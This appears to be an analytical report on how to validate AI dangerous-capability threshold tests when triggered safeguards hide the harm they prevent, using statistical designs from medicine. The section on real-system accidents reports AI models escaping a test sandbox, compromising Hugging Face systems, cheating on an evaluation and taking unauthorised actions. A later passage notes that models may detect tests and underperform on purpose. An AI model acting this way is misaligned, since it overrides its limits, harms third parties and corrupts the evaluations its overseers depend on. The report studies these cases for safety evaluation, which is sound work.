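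When all three hold, the method works well. In one of Boyer and colleagues' simulations, about half of 1,000 cases received a treatment, and the researchers wanted to know how well two versions of a prediction model would perform if no case received it. On the observed outcomes, the ordinary version looked better, with an average squared error of 2.9 against 5.5. Without treatment, its true error was 3.6 and the other version's was 1.0, so an evaluator who used the uncorrected results would have picked the worse model. Weighting recovered both true errors.

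Results on real data are less clear. Boyer and colleagues predicted cardiovascular disease among 4,149 Americans as if none of them had started taking statins. The standard model's error was 0.069 when measured against the observed outcomes, but 0.086, 0.090 or 0.109 when estimated by three methods that correct for statin use. The three estimates should agree if the calculations behind them are sound, so Boyer and colleagues suspect that at least one calculation was misspecified. An evaluator with only a handful of AI models could not even detect such a disagreement.

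*Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) extends the method to treatments that begin at different times. To estimate outcomes without treatment, the extended method stops counting each patient's follow-up on the day treatment starts, then gives more weight to similar patients who remain untreated. For AI, if employees used a flagged model for six weeks before the safeguards were ready, only those six weeks would count towards the estimate of what happens without safeguards.

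Keogh and van Geloven applied this method to 43,190 Americans waiting for a liver. The average predicted risk of dying, or of leaving the list because of worsening health, within three years was 54.1 percent without a transplant and 11.7 percent with one. The predictions for patients without a transplant were close to the weighted outcomes overall, but too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk ones. In simulations, the method usually did better than looking only at the untreated patients, even when they deliberately broke one of its assumptions.

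Donor livers are scarce, so many patients who would benefit from one are still waiting. But a developer that can apply safeguards to one flagged model can usually apply them to the next, and its policy requires it to. Positivity then fails, as it nearly did in the simulation by Pajouheshnia and colleagues in which almost all high-risk patients received treatment.

In the example of the 100 models, suppose developers had protected 49 of the 50 that scored far above the threshold. The one unprotected model would stand for all 50, so the estimate for the whole set would be 60 percent if it caused harm and 10 percent if it did not. If developers had protected all 50, the weight would be one divided by zero, and the method could not estimate the rate of harm among the models that matter most. If they had protected all 100, there would be no unprotected positives to reweight.

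Collecting more data would not help, because each new positive result would also trigger safeguards. Keogh and van Geloven advise researchers to consider only treatment strategies that a large enough group has followed. No developer follows the strategy of releasing flagged models without safeguards, except those whose models differ from the others in ways that are hard to adjust for.

### Borrowing the effect of the safeguards

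If there are no unprotected cases, a researcher can take the treatment's effect from another source. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, in which the researcher takes a drug's effect from randomised trials and fixes it in the risk model instead of estimating it from patients' records. The equivalent for AI is to measure how well the safeguards work against attacks by paid testers and combine that with the harm observed after release.

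This works only if the effect carries over from one population to the other. Paid testers may be more skilled than most attackers but less patient than the worst of them, just as a trial of a blood-pressure drug may have enrolled younger patients than a clinic sees. Because of such differences, the result should be given as a range.

Sperrin and colleagues also identified an error in the calculation that an AI developer could easily repeat. Suppose a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 140 starts taking a drug, and at the next visit it is 130. If the risk model accounts for both the drug and the lower reading, it counts much of the drug's benefit twice. They solve this by continuing to use the reading from before the treatment. When they applied their models to the records of 4 million people in Britain, this change removed the inconsistency between visits.

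Refusal training can lower a model's test score, so the score may already reflect the safeguards' effect. Suppose the risk without safeguards is 10 percent and the safeguards prevent 90 percent of it, leaving 1 percent. An evaluator who tests the protected model will estimate the risk at 1 percent, and if they then allow for the safeguards again, they will report 0.1 percent. The evaluator should start from the score with the safeguards off and allow for them once.

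### Comparing models on either side of the cut-off

Cases just above and just below a cut-off are similar but receive different treatment. For example, if patients get help only when their risk score is at least 80, a patient who scores 81 gets help and one who scores 79 does not. Researchers can compare the two groups' outcomes, a design called regression discontinuity.

*Effectiveness of an Emergency Department–Based Machine Learning Clinical Decision Support Tool* is a protocol for a study of this kind. An algorithm scores older emergency department patients on their risk of falling after they go home, and those above a threshold receive an intervention. The researchers plan to take patients within a band around the threshold and compare how many on each side return with a fall within six months. They assume that, without the intervention, the risk would rise smoothly with the score, with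 no jump at the threshold, and that patients do not manipulate whether they score above or below it. Since the threshold changes over time, they plan to compare patients who arrived around the same date, and to check whether the results depend on the width of the band.

For threshold tests, the design would compare models that score just above the cut-off with models that score just below it. If harm drops sharply above the cut-off, the safeguards are working, and the models just below it show roughly what the models just above it would have done without safeguards. The design is easy to justify ethically because no developer has to withhold safeguards from a flagged model, but it's much harder to carry out.

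The first obstacle is the small number of models. *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* covers 21 hospitals, where 80,424 patients had a high enough predicted risk to be assigned to a support programme. Anthropic and OpenAI's main positive results concern only six models. If 10 percent of models just below a cut-off caused harm and safeguards reduced that to 1 percent just above it, evaluators would need at least 130 models on each side for a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. They could include models further from the cut-off, but then the two groups would differ in capability as well as in safeguards.

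Some threshold tests, including Anthropic's, don't have a fixed cut-off. When a test does have one, the developer has more control over a model's score than a patient has over a risk score, because it can stop trying new prompts once the model is safely below the cut-off. With hundreds of models, an evaluator could check whether suspiciously many scores fall just under the cut-off, but two such scores wouldn't prove manipulation.

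Safeguards on one model can also increase the harm done with another, a problem called interference. If a developer restricts a model that scores 81, attackers can switch to one that scores 79. Comparing harm on either side of the cut-off would then exaggerate both the effect of the safeguards and the danger of the restricted model. Tests also change in response to earlier results. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk* (2025) proposes a version of the design for medical risk models that keep learning, where one patient's treatment can affect the next patient's prediction. Its simulations use a cardiovascular model and assume a well-defined intervention, an assumption that hardly fits safeguards that developers revise with every release.

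Even a perfect comparison would apply only to models near the cut-off. A developer has the most reason to worry about models far above it, but there is no similar model without safeguards to compare them with.

The design suits classifiers better. A classifier scores each conversation and blocks those above a fixed level, so a popular model produces many conversations just above and just below that level. An evaluator could compare what users in the two groups had learned an hour later, including anything they learned by rephrasing their questions. The evaluator could then estimate how much blocking achieves in borderline conversations, but would learn little about the classifier's effect on blatant ones.

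### Waiting for an open model to catch up

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer cannot monitor the copies, block their users or take them back. When such a model reaches the score at which another company restricted its own, evaluators only have to observe it to learn what happens when a model of roughly the same capability lacks those safeguards.

In July 2026, AISI published an estimate of how long open-weight models take to match closed models in computer security. It identified the closed models whose results most resembled those of two leading open-weight models, and measured the time between their releases.

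| Open-weight model | Closed models with similar results | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Simulated attacks on networks | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |

The lag was therefore 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI has fewer simulated attacks than narrow tasks, so it treats the attacks as weaker evidence. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* describes a separate study that put GLM-5, an earlier model, 5.7 months behind the best closed models.

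One of these pairs, GPT-5.3-Codex and GLM-5.2, is directly useful for validation. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks in February 2026. By June, people could download GLM-5.2, which did about as well on AISI's narrow tasks, without the safeguards OpenAI had applied to its own model. DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals were easy to get past, so models of this kind come close to the unprotected state that the harm claim describes. If GPT-5.3-Codex would have caused serious harm without its safeguards, then GLM-5.2 should be causing some serious harm.

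The inference has several weak points. Two models with equal scores on one set of tasks may not be equally capable. GLM-5.2, for example, matched a February model on the narrow tasks but only a model from the previous November on the simulated attacks. AISI also probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their full capability. Finally, its estimate covers only computer security, and the gap between open and closed models may be different in biology.

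Defenders use the months before an open model catches up with a restricted one. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before the same capability becomes available without safeguards. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports, for example, that AI systems in an American government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. If defenders have fixed half of the weaknesses by the time an open model arrives, four successful attacks with that model correspond to about eight had the restricted model been released without safeguards on day one. The head start is partly an effect of the safeguards, because restricting a model to vetted users gives defenders time to strengthen their systems first.

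Much of the misuse would also go unseen. People can run open-weight models on their own computers, so developers can't review their conversations, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. If an open model contributed to ten attacks and investigators had a 5 percent chance of tracing each one to it, they would have a 60 percent chance of tracing none. Six months without an attack traced to the model is therefore poor evidence that the earlier warning was wrong.

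Other differences bias the estimate in the opposite direction. An attacker can retrain an open model, and no developer can ban the attacker from using it. Open models are also cheaper. At the prices AISI used, a full attempt at its simulated corporate attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A closed model without its extra safeguards would still have had refusal training, a higher price and accounts the developer could close, so it might have done less harm than an equivalent open model.

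Evaluators could strengthen the comparison by looking at changes over time instead of individual attacks. Before an open model is released, they would divide attacks into those that need the capability in question and those that don't, so that they couldn't later pick the division that gives the most striking result. In a hypothetical case, attacks that need the capability rise from 40 to 70 in the six months after release, while other attacks rise 10 percent, from 200 to 220. A 10 percent rise would have taken the first group from 40 to 44, so the excess is 26. This method removes the effect of a general increase in crime or reporting, but it would not separate the effect of the open model from that of other new tools that help with the same kind of attack.

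A clear rise would support the harm claim for the restricted model. Without one, the claim would lose some credibility, but how much would depend on the quality of detection and on changes in defences. Later comparisons may also take longer to become possible. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the next leading open-weight model was better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software but still far behind the best American models. It did not refuse to help with such attacks, so it will add to the evidence on weaker models but provide little on the strongest ones.

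### Trying the test on older models

Back-testing means running a current test on older models whose effects after release are known. Developers released most of these models without the safeguards that a positive result now triggers, and no large-scale harm is known to have followed, so a sound test should return a negative result for nearly all of them.

Running the test on older models mainly measures specificity. If the test clears 30 out of 30 older models, the true rate of false alarms among similar models is probably below 10 percent. Such a result provides almost no evidence about sensitivity, because the set contains no known dangerous models for the test to detect.

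Clearing weak models is also easy. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a success rate of just over 10 percent on one group of cyber tasks for models in early 2024, and the first model able to complete expert-level tasks appeared only in 2025. A validation set made up mostly of models from before 2025 would make any test look more accurate than it is. The most informative cases are the strongest models that developers released without triggered safeguards, since a test is most likely to flag those by mistake.

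Comparing models over time requires keeping the tasks the same. For this reason, AISI's estimate of the lag uses 70 of its 96 narrow tasks, and only eight of the 70 are at expert level. The study described in *Import AI 452* goes back further, covering models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-5.3-Codex and others from 2026. It uses several existing test sets and 291 new tasks, and ten security professionals estimated how long the new tasks take. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours. With a series like this, an evaluator can count how many past releases each possible threshold would have flagged.

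The evaluator should not use models that helped the developer choose the passing score, because the test will fit them too well. Newer models may have seen published tasks during training, which would inflate their scores relative to older models. An older model may have a clean record because the available tools were weak or attackers weren't interested, so a positive result for it is not necessarily false. Open-weight models are convenient because, as AISI points out, their providers cannot change or withdraw them, so an evaluator can be sure of testing the same model that people used.

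### When models under test reach real systems

Accidents in 2026 provided evidence that no ethics committee would have let researchers gather on purpose. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, gained internet access and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS adds that the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation, and that other leading models later turned out to have escaped controlled tests. Agents in AISI's cyber evaluations also acted against real targets.

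These events support the capability claim better than a simulated attack can. Without a person directing each step, the models got into Hugging Face's real systems, which nobody had set up for an AI model to attack.

The incidents do not show how often such an attack would succeed, because OpenAI's models were not assigned to a known number of similar targets. They also do not show how much the same models would help a human criminal. CSIS distinguishes a model's capability from its misalignment, meaning a failure to behave as its developers intended, and notes that either can exist without the other. The July incident involved both. A model with the same skill that stayed within its instructions would have caused no incident, but a threshold test that measured only skill could have given it the same score.

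Whether the incidents support a threshold test depends on what the test had found beforehand. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks five months before the July incident, but CSIS does not identify the models involved in that incident. Claude Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's evaluations. Anthropic had treated that model as dangerous in June, but for chemical and biological weapons, so its behaviour in a cyber test neither confirms nor refutes that result.

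Even a correct warning might not have prevented the July incident, because the models were still in testing and OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models. CSIS cites a timeline in which OpenAI had discovered unauthorised activity by models in training some weeks earlier, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. If the timeline is right, the company already had a warning that did not depend on any threshold, and its response was too narrow.

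To use such incidents for validation, an evaluator needs the exact version of the model, the date and domain of its latest threshold result, and the safeguards in force at the time. A positive result in the same domain before the incident would count as confirmed, and a negative one as a miss. If the developer had not yet tested the model, the incident would count neither way. If the July incident contributed to OpenAI's September decision to classify GPT-6 Astra as Critical, it can't also serve as independent confirmation of that decision.

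### The designs side by side

| Design | What it compares | What has to be true | Feasible for AI | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | A new test's unused results with later outcomes | Nobody acts on the results | Yes, but slow, and only for models without triggered safeguards | Yes, if a serious result ends the silence |
| Random withholding from flagged models | Protected and unprotected positives | The lottery is fair and attackers do not switch between models | No, there are too few models | Not for catastrophic harm |
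| Randomising lesser measures | Accounts or applicants under slightly different rules | People stay in their assigned group | Yes | Yes, where errors are minor and reversible |
| Inverse probability weighting | Unprotected positives, weighted to represent all positives | Every kind of positive sometimes goes unprotected, for recorded reasons | Not while every positive gets safeguards | Yes, it uses existing records |
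| Borrowed estimate of effectiveness | Observed harm with the safeguards' effect measured elsewhere | The effect is the same for real attackers | Yes, with a wide range of error | Yes |
| Cut-off comparison | Cases just above and just below the passing score | Risk would not jump at the cut-off, and nobody steers the scores | Not for models, but possibly for classifier decisions | Yes |
| Open-weight comparison | A restricted model with a later open one | Similar scores mean similar ability, and evaluators can allow for better defences and unseen misuse | Yes, mainly in computer security | Yes for observers, but not as a reason to publish weights |
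| Back-testing | The current test's results with older models' records | The older models were harmless and did not help set the passing score | Yes, mainly for false alarms | Yes |
| Accidental exposure | Earlier test results with what a model did to real systems | The results came first and concerned the same danger | Only after an accident | Never as a plan, though investigators should use what happened |

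## Weighing the evidence and deciding whether to keep the threshold

Most of these study designs take months of work or depend on rare cases, but anyone can notice that a year has passed without incident since a positive result. Calls to relax a threshold are likely to start with that observation, so a developer needs to know how strong that evidence is.

### What a quiet year proves

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a flagged model is dangerous. Without safeguards, a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of causing harm each year, and a harmless one has no chance. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the model is dangerous after a year without harm:

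0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47.4 percent

If safeguards have an effectiveness (e) of 0.9, a dangerous model has only a 1 percent chance of causing harm in a year, and the same calculation gives 49.7 percent. Lowering the evaluator's probability that the model is dangerous from 50 percent to 10 percent would take 21 quiet years without safeguards and 219 with them.

A quiet year is weak evidence both because the harm is rare and because the safeguards prevent most of it. The table shows the evaluator's probability after one quiet year, starting from 50 percent each time.

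| Yearly chance that a dangerous, unprotected model causes harm | After a quiet year without safeguards | After a quiet year with safeguards (e = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.1% | 47.6% |
| 10% | 47.4% | 49.7% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 49.97% |

If a dangerous model would often cause harm, a year without incidents or safeguards is almost conclusive evidence that the model is not dangerous, and adding safeguards removes almost all of that evidence. Safeguards remove little evidence when harm would be rare, because a year without incidents would have shown little anyway.

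An evaluator can reduce the rarity problem by watching more models for longer, or by counting something more common than catastrophe, such as material help to would-be attackers. Watching more models for longer helps much less when safeguards prevent the harm being counted. If the safeguards have an effectiveness of 0.9, the evaluator needs about ten times as many years without a catastrophe to get the same evidence, and at 0.99 about a hundred times as many. An evaluator who does not know how effective the safeguards are cannot tell, however many years pass without a catastrophe, whether the models were safe or the safeguards worked.

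A developer can't credit safeguards for every year without harm, though. If it released a dangerous model without the safeguards that a positive result triggers, and the model did no harm, the only remaining explanation is that such harm is rare.

An incident would be much stronger evidence than a quiet year. Suppose investigators wrongly blame one harmless model in 1,000 each year. If they traced an attack to the protected model in the example, the evaluator's probability that the model is dangerous should rise from 50 to about 92 percent.

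### Warnings about weaker models

Years without an incident also lead some people to distrust whoever gave the warning. They argue that safety advocates' worries about the next AI model deserve little attention because the earlier models they worried about turned out to be fine. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* with the example of a patient who takes an experimental drug against a doctor's advice. The doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and each time the patient is fine. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

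The doctor had said only that each dose might be the dangerous one, and a safe outcome does not refute that. Alexander uses two theories that seem equally likely at first to show how little a safe outcome should change anyone's mind. One theory gives each step a 2 percent chance of disaster, and the other gives it none. After three safe steps, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50 to 48.5 percent. He thinks critics of a California AI safety bill made the same mistake as the patient when they argued that fears about smaller models had proved groundless.

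His reply depends on the risk rising with each step, as it does with a drug dose. Cyber capability has risen quickly. CSIS cites AISI's May 2026 finding that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. A clean record for a model released a year earlier therefore describes a much less capable system.

Alexander accepts that some people who give repeated warnings should lose trust. His example is someone who predicts before every election that the winners will abolish democracy. The risk doesn't rise from one election to the next, so her listeners should lose trust quickly if she puts the chance at 98 percent and slowly if she puts it at 2 percent.

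Safeguards complicate this advice. Suppose a developer claims that each of three flagged models would have a 90 percent chance of causing harm within a year if released unprotected. A critic says the chance is practically zero, and an observer gives each view a 50 percent chance of being right. If a year passed without harm and the models had no safeguards, the observer's confidence in the developer's claim should fall to 0.1 percent. If the models had safeguards that cut the chance of harm by 90 percent, it should fall only to 43 percent. Even a greatly exaggerated warning can therefore remain credible after several years without harm, and critics have good reason to demand other evidence.

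Critics are also right that past mistakes can count against a particular test. A warning that a model might be dangerous and should be checked is still reasonable after the check finds nothing. But if a developer says that a model has a dangerous capability and harder tests show that it does not, the threshold test gave a false positive. It may well give the same false result for the next model, even if AI as a whole is becoming more dangerous.

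### How many failures show that a capability is absent

Evaluators can learn more by trying to make a model do the dangerous task than by waiting to see whether someone else does. If a model succeeds in a share s of attempts, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − s)ⁿ. At a success rate of 5 percent, 59 straight failures would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so an evaluator who sees no success in 59 attempts can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 straight failures, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes nearly 3,000.

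AISI's published results on simulated network attacks usually come from ten attempts. A model that fails all ten could still have a success rate of up to 26 percent.

How low the success rate needs to be depends on how easily an attacker can try again. At 4 percent per attempt, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has an 87 percent chance of at least one success. That is a serious danger in computer security, where an attempt may take little time or money and the attacker can see at once whether it worked. In biology, each attempt may take months and use up materials.

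Small tests can also fail to clear models that should pass. A model with a true success rate of 1 percent has only a 55 percent chance of failing all 59 attempts, which it must do to pass. If the evaluator makes 93 attempts and allows one success, the conclusion is just as strong and the model's chance of passing rises to 76 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that uplift studies have a 95 percent chance of detecting a real effect, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than a false alarm.

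In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited negative findings rest on too few trials to support the policy claims that accompany them. They derive tests for deciding whether a capability's success rate is below a chosen limit. In one of these, a sequential test, the evaluator reassesses the evidence after each trial and stops once it meets a standard set beforehand. When the capability is absent, this test takes up to 40 percent fewer trials on average.

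They also correct for testing several capabilities at once, because each extra test is another chance to clear a model wrongly. With ten capabilities, the Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, divides the permitted 5 percent error rate by ten. The evaluator then needs to see the model fail 104 times in a row for each capability, instead of 59.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) covers eight widely used sets of test prompts, each containing between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Most of the sets check whether a model gives harmful answers. A clean result on any of the seven largest would show with 95 percent confidence that the harmful-answer rate is below 1 percent, but none of the sets is large enough to show that it is below 0.1 percent. Kaur concludes that clean results are useful evidence about common failures and nearly worthless for very rare ones. For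 the rarest failures, a developer would need a different kind of evidence rather than more prompts.

These counts assume that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. If evaluators write ten variations on each of 30 questions, a model that fails one variation will probably fail the others too. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group of ten, 300 attempts provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. It also matters whether evaluators count prompts or responses. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts to Claude 2, an early model, had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. As Kaur points out, nobody can work out from this how often a user would receive a bad response.

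Even 299 independent failures are evidence only about the kinds of attempts the evaluators made. Barnett and Thiergart explain that a score on a standard set of questions predicts performance on other questions from the same set, but real attackers do not draw their tasks from it. Software built after release could also give the model new abilities, so *Safety Cases* (2024) asks developers to show a large margin of safety when they claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

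A skilled team that adapts its approach can learn more from fewer trials. Kaur counts such a team's whole campaign as one trial because each attempt builds on the last. The campaign's value as evidence depends on how often the team succeeds with dangerous models and how often it seems to succeed with safe ones. If those rates are 90 and 10 percent, a failed campaign is nine times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one. It would lower an evaluator's probability that the model is dangerous from 50 to 10 percent, as much as 21 quiet years without safeguards or 219 with them. If the rates are 90 and 85 percent, it would lower the probability only to 40 percent.

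To measure the first of these rates, the team needs a positive control, a model that definitely has the capability. The models with planted skills described earlier could be used. Kaur warns that a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms would make the team look better at finding dangers than it is.

### Warnings that come late

A test may raise no false alarms only because it triggers too late. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that capability thresholds can be rather abstract and that testers can't run evaluations constantly. A model may therefore pass a threshold some time before anyone notices.

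Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this delay. They place AI systems on a scale of danger from 0 to 10 and assume that danger rises by one point per period. The developer's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. Each stretch of the scale has a detection rate k, which is higher where the tests are better. If k is constant, the chance that the tests have failed to detect a crossing is:

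chance of a miss = exp(−k × d)

Here d is how far the system has moved past the threshold. When the system is one point past it, the chance of a miss is 14 percent if k is 2 and 61 percent if k is 0.5. The developer's estimate of danger also tends to fall below the true level by about 1/k, which is half a point with the better tests (k = 2) and two points with the worse ones (k = 0.5).

Bova and colleagues put the threshold at 5 and compare two sets of tests. In the last two rows of the table, the tests become much weaker above level 6, which could happen if nobody had the resources to build harder ones.

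| Tests | Detection rate | Average delay, if the tests detect the crossing | Chance of never detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good throughout | 2 | 0.5 periods | Close to zero |
| Weaker throughout | 0.5 | 1.5 periods | Just under 10% |
| Good, but few hard tests | 2, then 0.1 above level 6 | Just under 0.5 periods | About 10% |
| Weaker, and few hard tests | 0.5, then 0.1 above level 6 | 1.27 periods | 40% |

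If the threshold lies above the point where the tests become weak, the chance that testers miss a model crossing it rises above 80 percent. A lower threshold gives them more opportunities to notice the crossing, which is a reason for a safety buffer. But Bova and colleagues find that testing only around the threshold leaves a developer without warning that dangerous capabilities are approaching. They recommend splitting the testing budget between tests near the current level of capability and harder ones.

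The model shows that a developer should ask how good its hard tests are before treating a series of negative results as reassuring. Its numbers are illustrative and it assumes that tests never produce false positives, so it can't show whether a developer is being too cautious.

### Whether the test is worth keeping

A test can make many errors and still be useful, so accuracy alone can't settle whether to keep it. Medical researchers use net benefit, which combines correct and false alarms in a single figure:

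net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP count true and false positives, as before, and n is the number of cases. The threshold probability, p, is the risk at which safeguards become worthwhile. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains p using a doctor who will do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. That doctor's p is 10 percent, so the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. The formula therefore counts each false positive as one-ninth of a true positive.

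Applying the method to AI is an inference. In the earlier example of 1,000 releases, the test flagged 100 models, 60 of which would have caused harm without safeguards. With p at 10 percent, the net benefit is 0.06 − 0.04/9 = 0.056, equivalent to finding 56 dangerous models per 1,000 with no false alarms. Safeguards that are 90 percent effective would prevent 54 of the 60 harms. If an evaluator counted those 54 models as false alarms, the net benefit would appear to be 0.006 − 0.094/9 = −0.004, and the evaluator would conclude that the developer should drop a valuable test.

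A test also has to do better than applying safeguards to every model or to none. Applying them to none always has a net benefit of zero. The comparison depends on p, and people will disagree about its value. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a paper on screening for opioid misuse, plots net benefit for every value of p from 5 to 50 percent. The table gives a similar comparison for the 1,000 releases.

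| p | How much worse a miss is than needless safeguards | Test, averted harm counted as true positives | Test, averted harm counted as false positives | Safeguards for every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.060 |
| 5% | 19 times | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 9 times | 0.056 | −0.004 | −0.034 |
| 20% | 4 times | 0.050 | −0.018 | −0.164 |
| 50% | Equally bad | 0.020 | −0.088 | −0.862 |

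With averted harm counted correctly, following the test is the best policy if p is between 1 and 60 percent. If p is above 60 percent, even flagged models are not dangerous enough to justify safeguards. If p is below 1 percent, the developer should apply safeguards to every model, because even those the test clears are too risky without them. In this example, someone who thinks a miss is hundreds of times worse than needless safeguards should therefore want safeguards on every release.

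The evaluator rarely knows how many positive results were correct, but may not need to know to make the decision. In the earlier example of ten positive results, four were confirmed or averted, two were false and four were unresolved. At a p of 10 percent, the ten results are worth 3.3 true positives if all the unresolved ones were false, and 7.8 if they were all correct. Both values are above zero, so the developer should keep the test either way. The value would fall to zero if the developer counted only the one confirmed case as correct and the other nine as false.

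Choosing p means deciding what the safeguards cost and how well they work. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug with a 1 percent risk of a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If the drug prevents 10 percent of heart attacks, it is worth taking only when the risk of one is at least 10 percent. If it prevents 20 percent of them, the minimum falls to 5 percent. The same reasoning for safeguards gives:

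p = cost of the safeguards / (e × cost of the harm)

Better safeguards make it sensible to act on weaker warnings, even though they also make the warnings look less accurate by preventing the harm that would have confirmed them. If the safeguards had no effect, the record would show the test's true accuracy, but there would be no reason to trigger them.

In this example, p is a probability of harm. A developer that validates only the capability claim has to convert p into a probability that the model has the capability. Suppose safeguards are worthwhile when the risk of harm is at least 0.1 percent, and one in 100 models with the capability would cause harm if unprotected. Safeguards are then worthwhile when the chance that the model has the capability is at least 10 percent.

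Sometimes it is better to move the passing score than to drop the test. Suppose a higher score would clear 20 of the 100 flagged models, and only one of those 20 is dangerous. Their 5 percent risk is below the 10 percent at which safeguards become worthwhile, so raising the score would increase the net benefit slightly, from 0.0556 to 0.0567. Evaluators who want to adjust a threshold should therefore study the models near it, since the average risk of all flagged models is a poor guide to theirs.

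With so few cases, the evaluator may find no statistically significant difference between keeping the test and dropping it. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should still choose the option with the best expected result. They compare this to taking the bus route that has been faster on average, even if the difference could be due to chance. Uncertainty is a reason to collect more evidence, but the developer still has to decide whether to use the test in the meantime.

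### What false alarms cost

A developer that ignores the harm done by needless safeguards will set p too low. Researchers lose time when a classifier blocks legitimate biology or security work, and some abandon the research or switch to a rival's model. A count of blocked conversations measures this harm poorly, because the same block might delay a student by a minute and a vaccine team by a week. XSTest, one of the sets that Kaur examined, measures how often a model refuses 250 safe prompts. A developer could run such prompts with and without the triggered safeguards, but it would still need to ask researchers how the blocks affected their work.

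Delaying a release affects the developer and the public differently. Bova and colleagues describe how competition pushes companies to keep safety testing short, since the first to release a product may gain a lasting advantage. If customers switch to an equally good rival during a delay, the developer loses revenue but the public loses little. If the model would have sped up medical research, patients lose too. When a test misses a dangerous capability, the harm falls mostly on people outside the company. A developer that sets p by its own profits will therefore set it too high, and outsiders should have a say in it.

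False alarms can also make people ignore later warnings, a harm that the net benefit formula leaves out. Suppose each false alarm makes the company's leadership one percentage point more likely to ignore the next true warning. If a miss is nine times as bad as needless safeguards, this makes each false alarm 9 percent worse. An increase of five percentage points would make it 45 percent worse. A developer can limit this harm by stating probabilities. If it says a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, one harmless model will not discredit the developer.

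Fear of false alarms is also dangerous. Bova and colleagues warn that a company close to a deadline may engage in motivated reasoning, dismissing an early warning as a false positive and then focusing on tests that justify the dismissal. The company would then treat the model as safer than it was, even though it had detected the danger in time.

### A plan fixed in advance

A developer can guard against this by deciding, before it knows the results, how it will judge the test. Kaur calls for developers to register their harm categories, sampling methods and decision criteria before they decide whether to deploy. Bova and colleagues suggest stating which results would show that current estimates of danger are accurate and which would show bias. Since some details could help attackers, Vaccaro and colleagues propose secure registration with government AI safety institutes.

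The following plan is for a hypothetical cyberattack threshold. Its numbers are examples, and I inferred how to combine its elements from the methods above.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the triggered safeguards off, an outside team can get the model to complete a named simulated attack in at least 5 percent of attempts within a year of release |
| Reference standard | The team spends three months improving its prompts and tools, then makes 59 independent attempts. No success refutes the claim, seven or more confirm it, and one to six leave it unresolved |
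| Sample of negatives | A random half of the models the test cleared, with those that narrowly passed as a separate group |
| Range of e | 0.5 to 0.95, with a best estimate of 0.9, based on attacks by paid testers |
| Rule for lifting safeguards | Two teams, working separately, each refute the claim. Time without harm does not count |
| Assessor | An outside body that chooses the sample, runs or supervises the tests, and can publish its verdict |

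Making 59 attempts would cost about $10,000 at $168 each, which is GPT-6.2 Astra's cost per run on AISI's hardest simulated network. The team's three months of preparation would cost far more.

The range for e, the safeguards' effectiveness, limits what the developer can conclude from the harm it observes. Suppose ten flagged models go two years without causing harm. With 95 percent confidence, the risk with safeguards is then below 26 percent per model. If e is 0.5, the risk without safeguards is below 52 percent. If e is 0.9, the risk without them could be as high as 100 percent. The developer should fix the range beforehand so that it can't later choose the value that best suits its argument.

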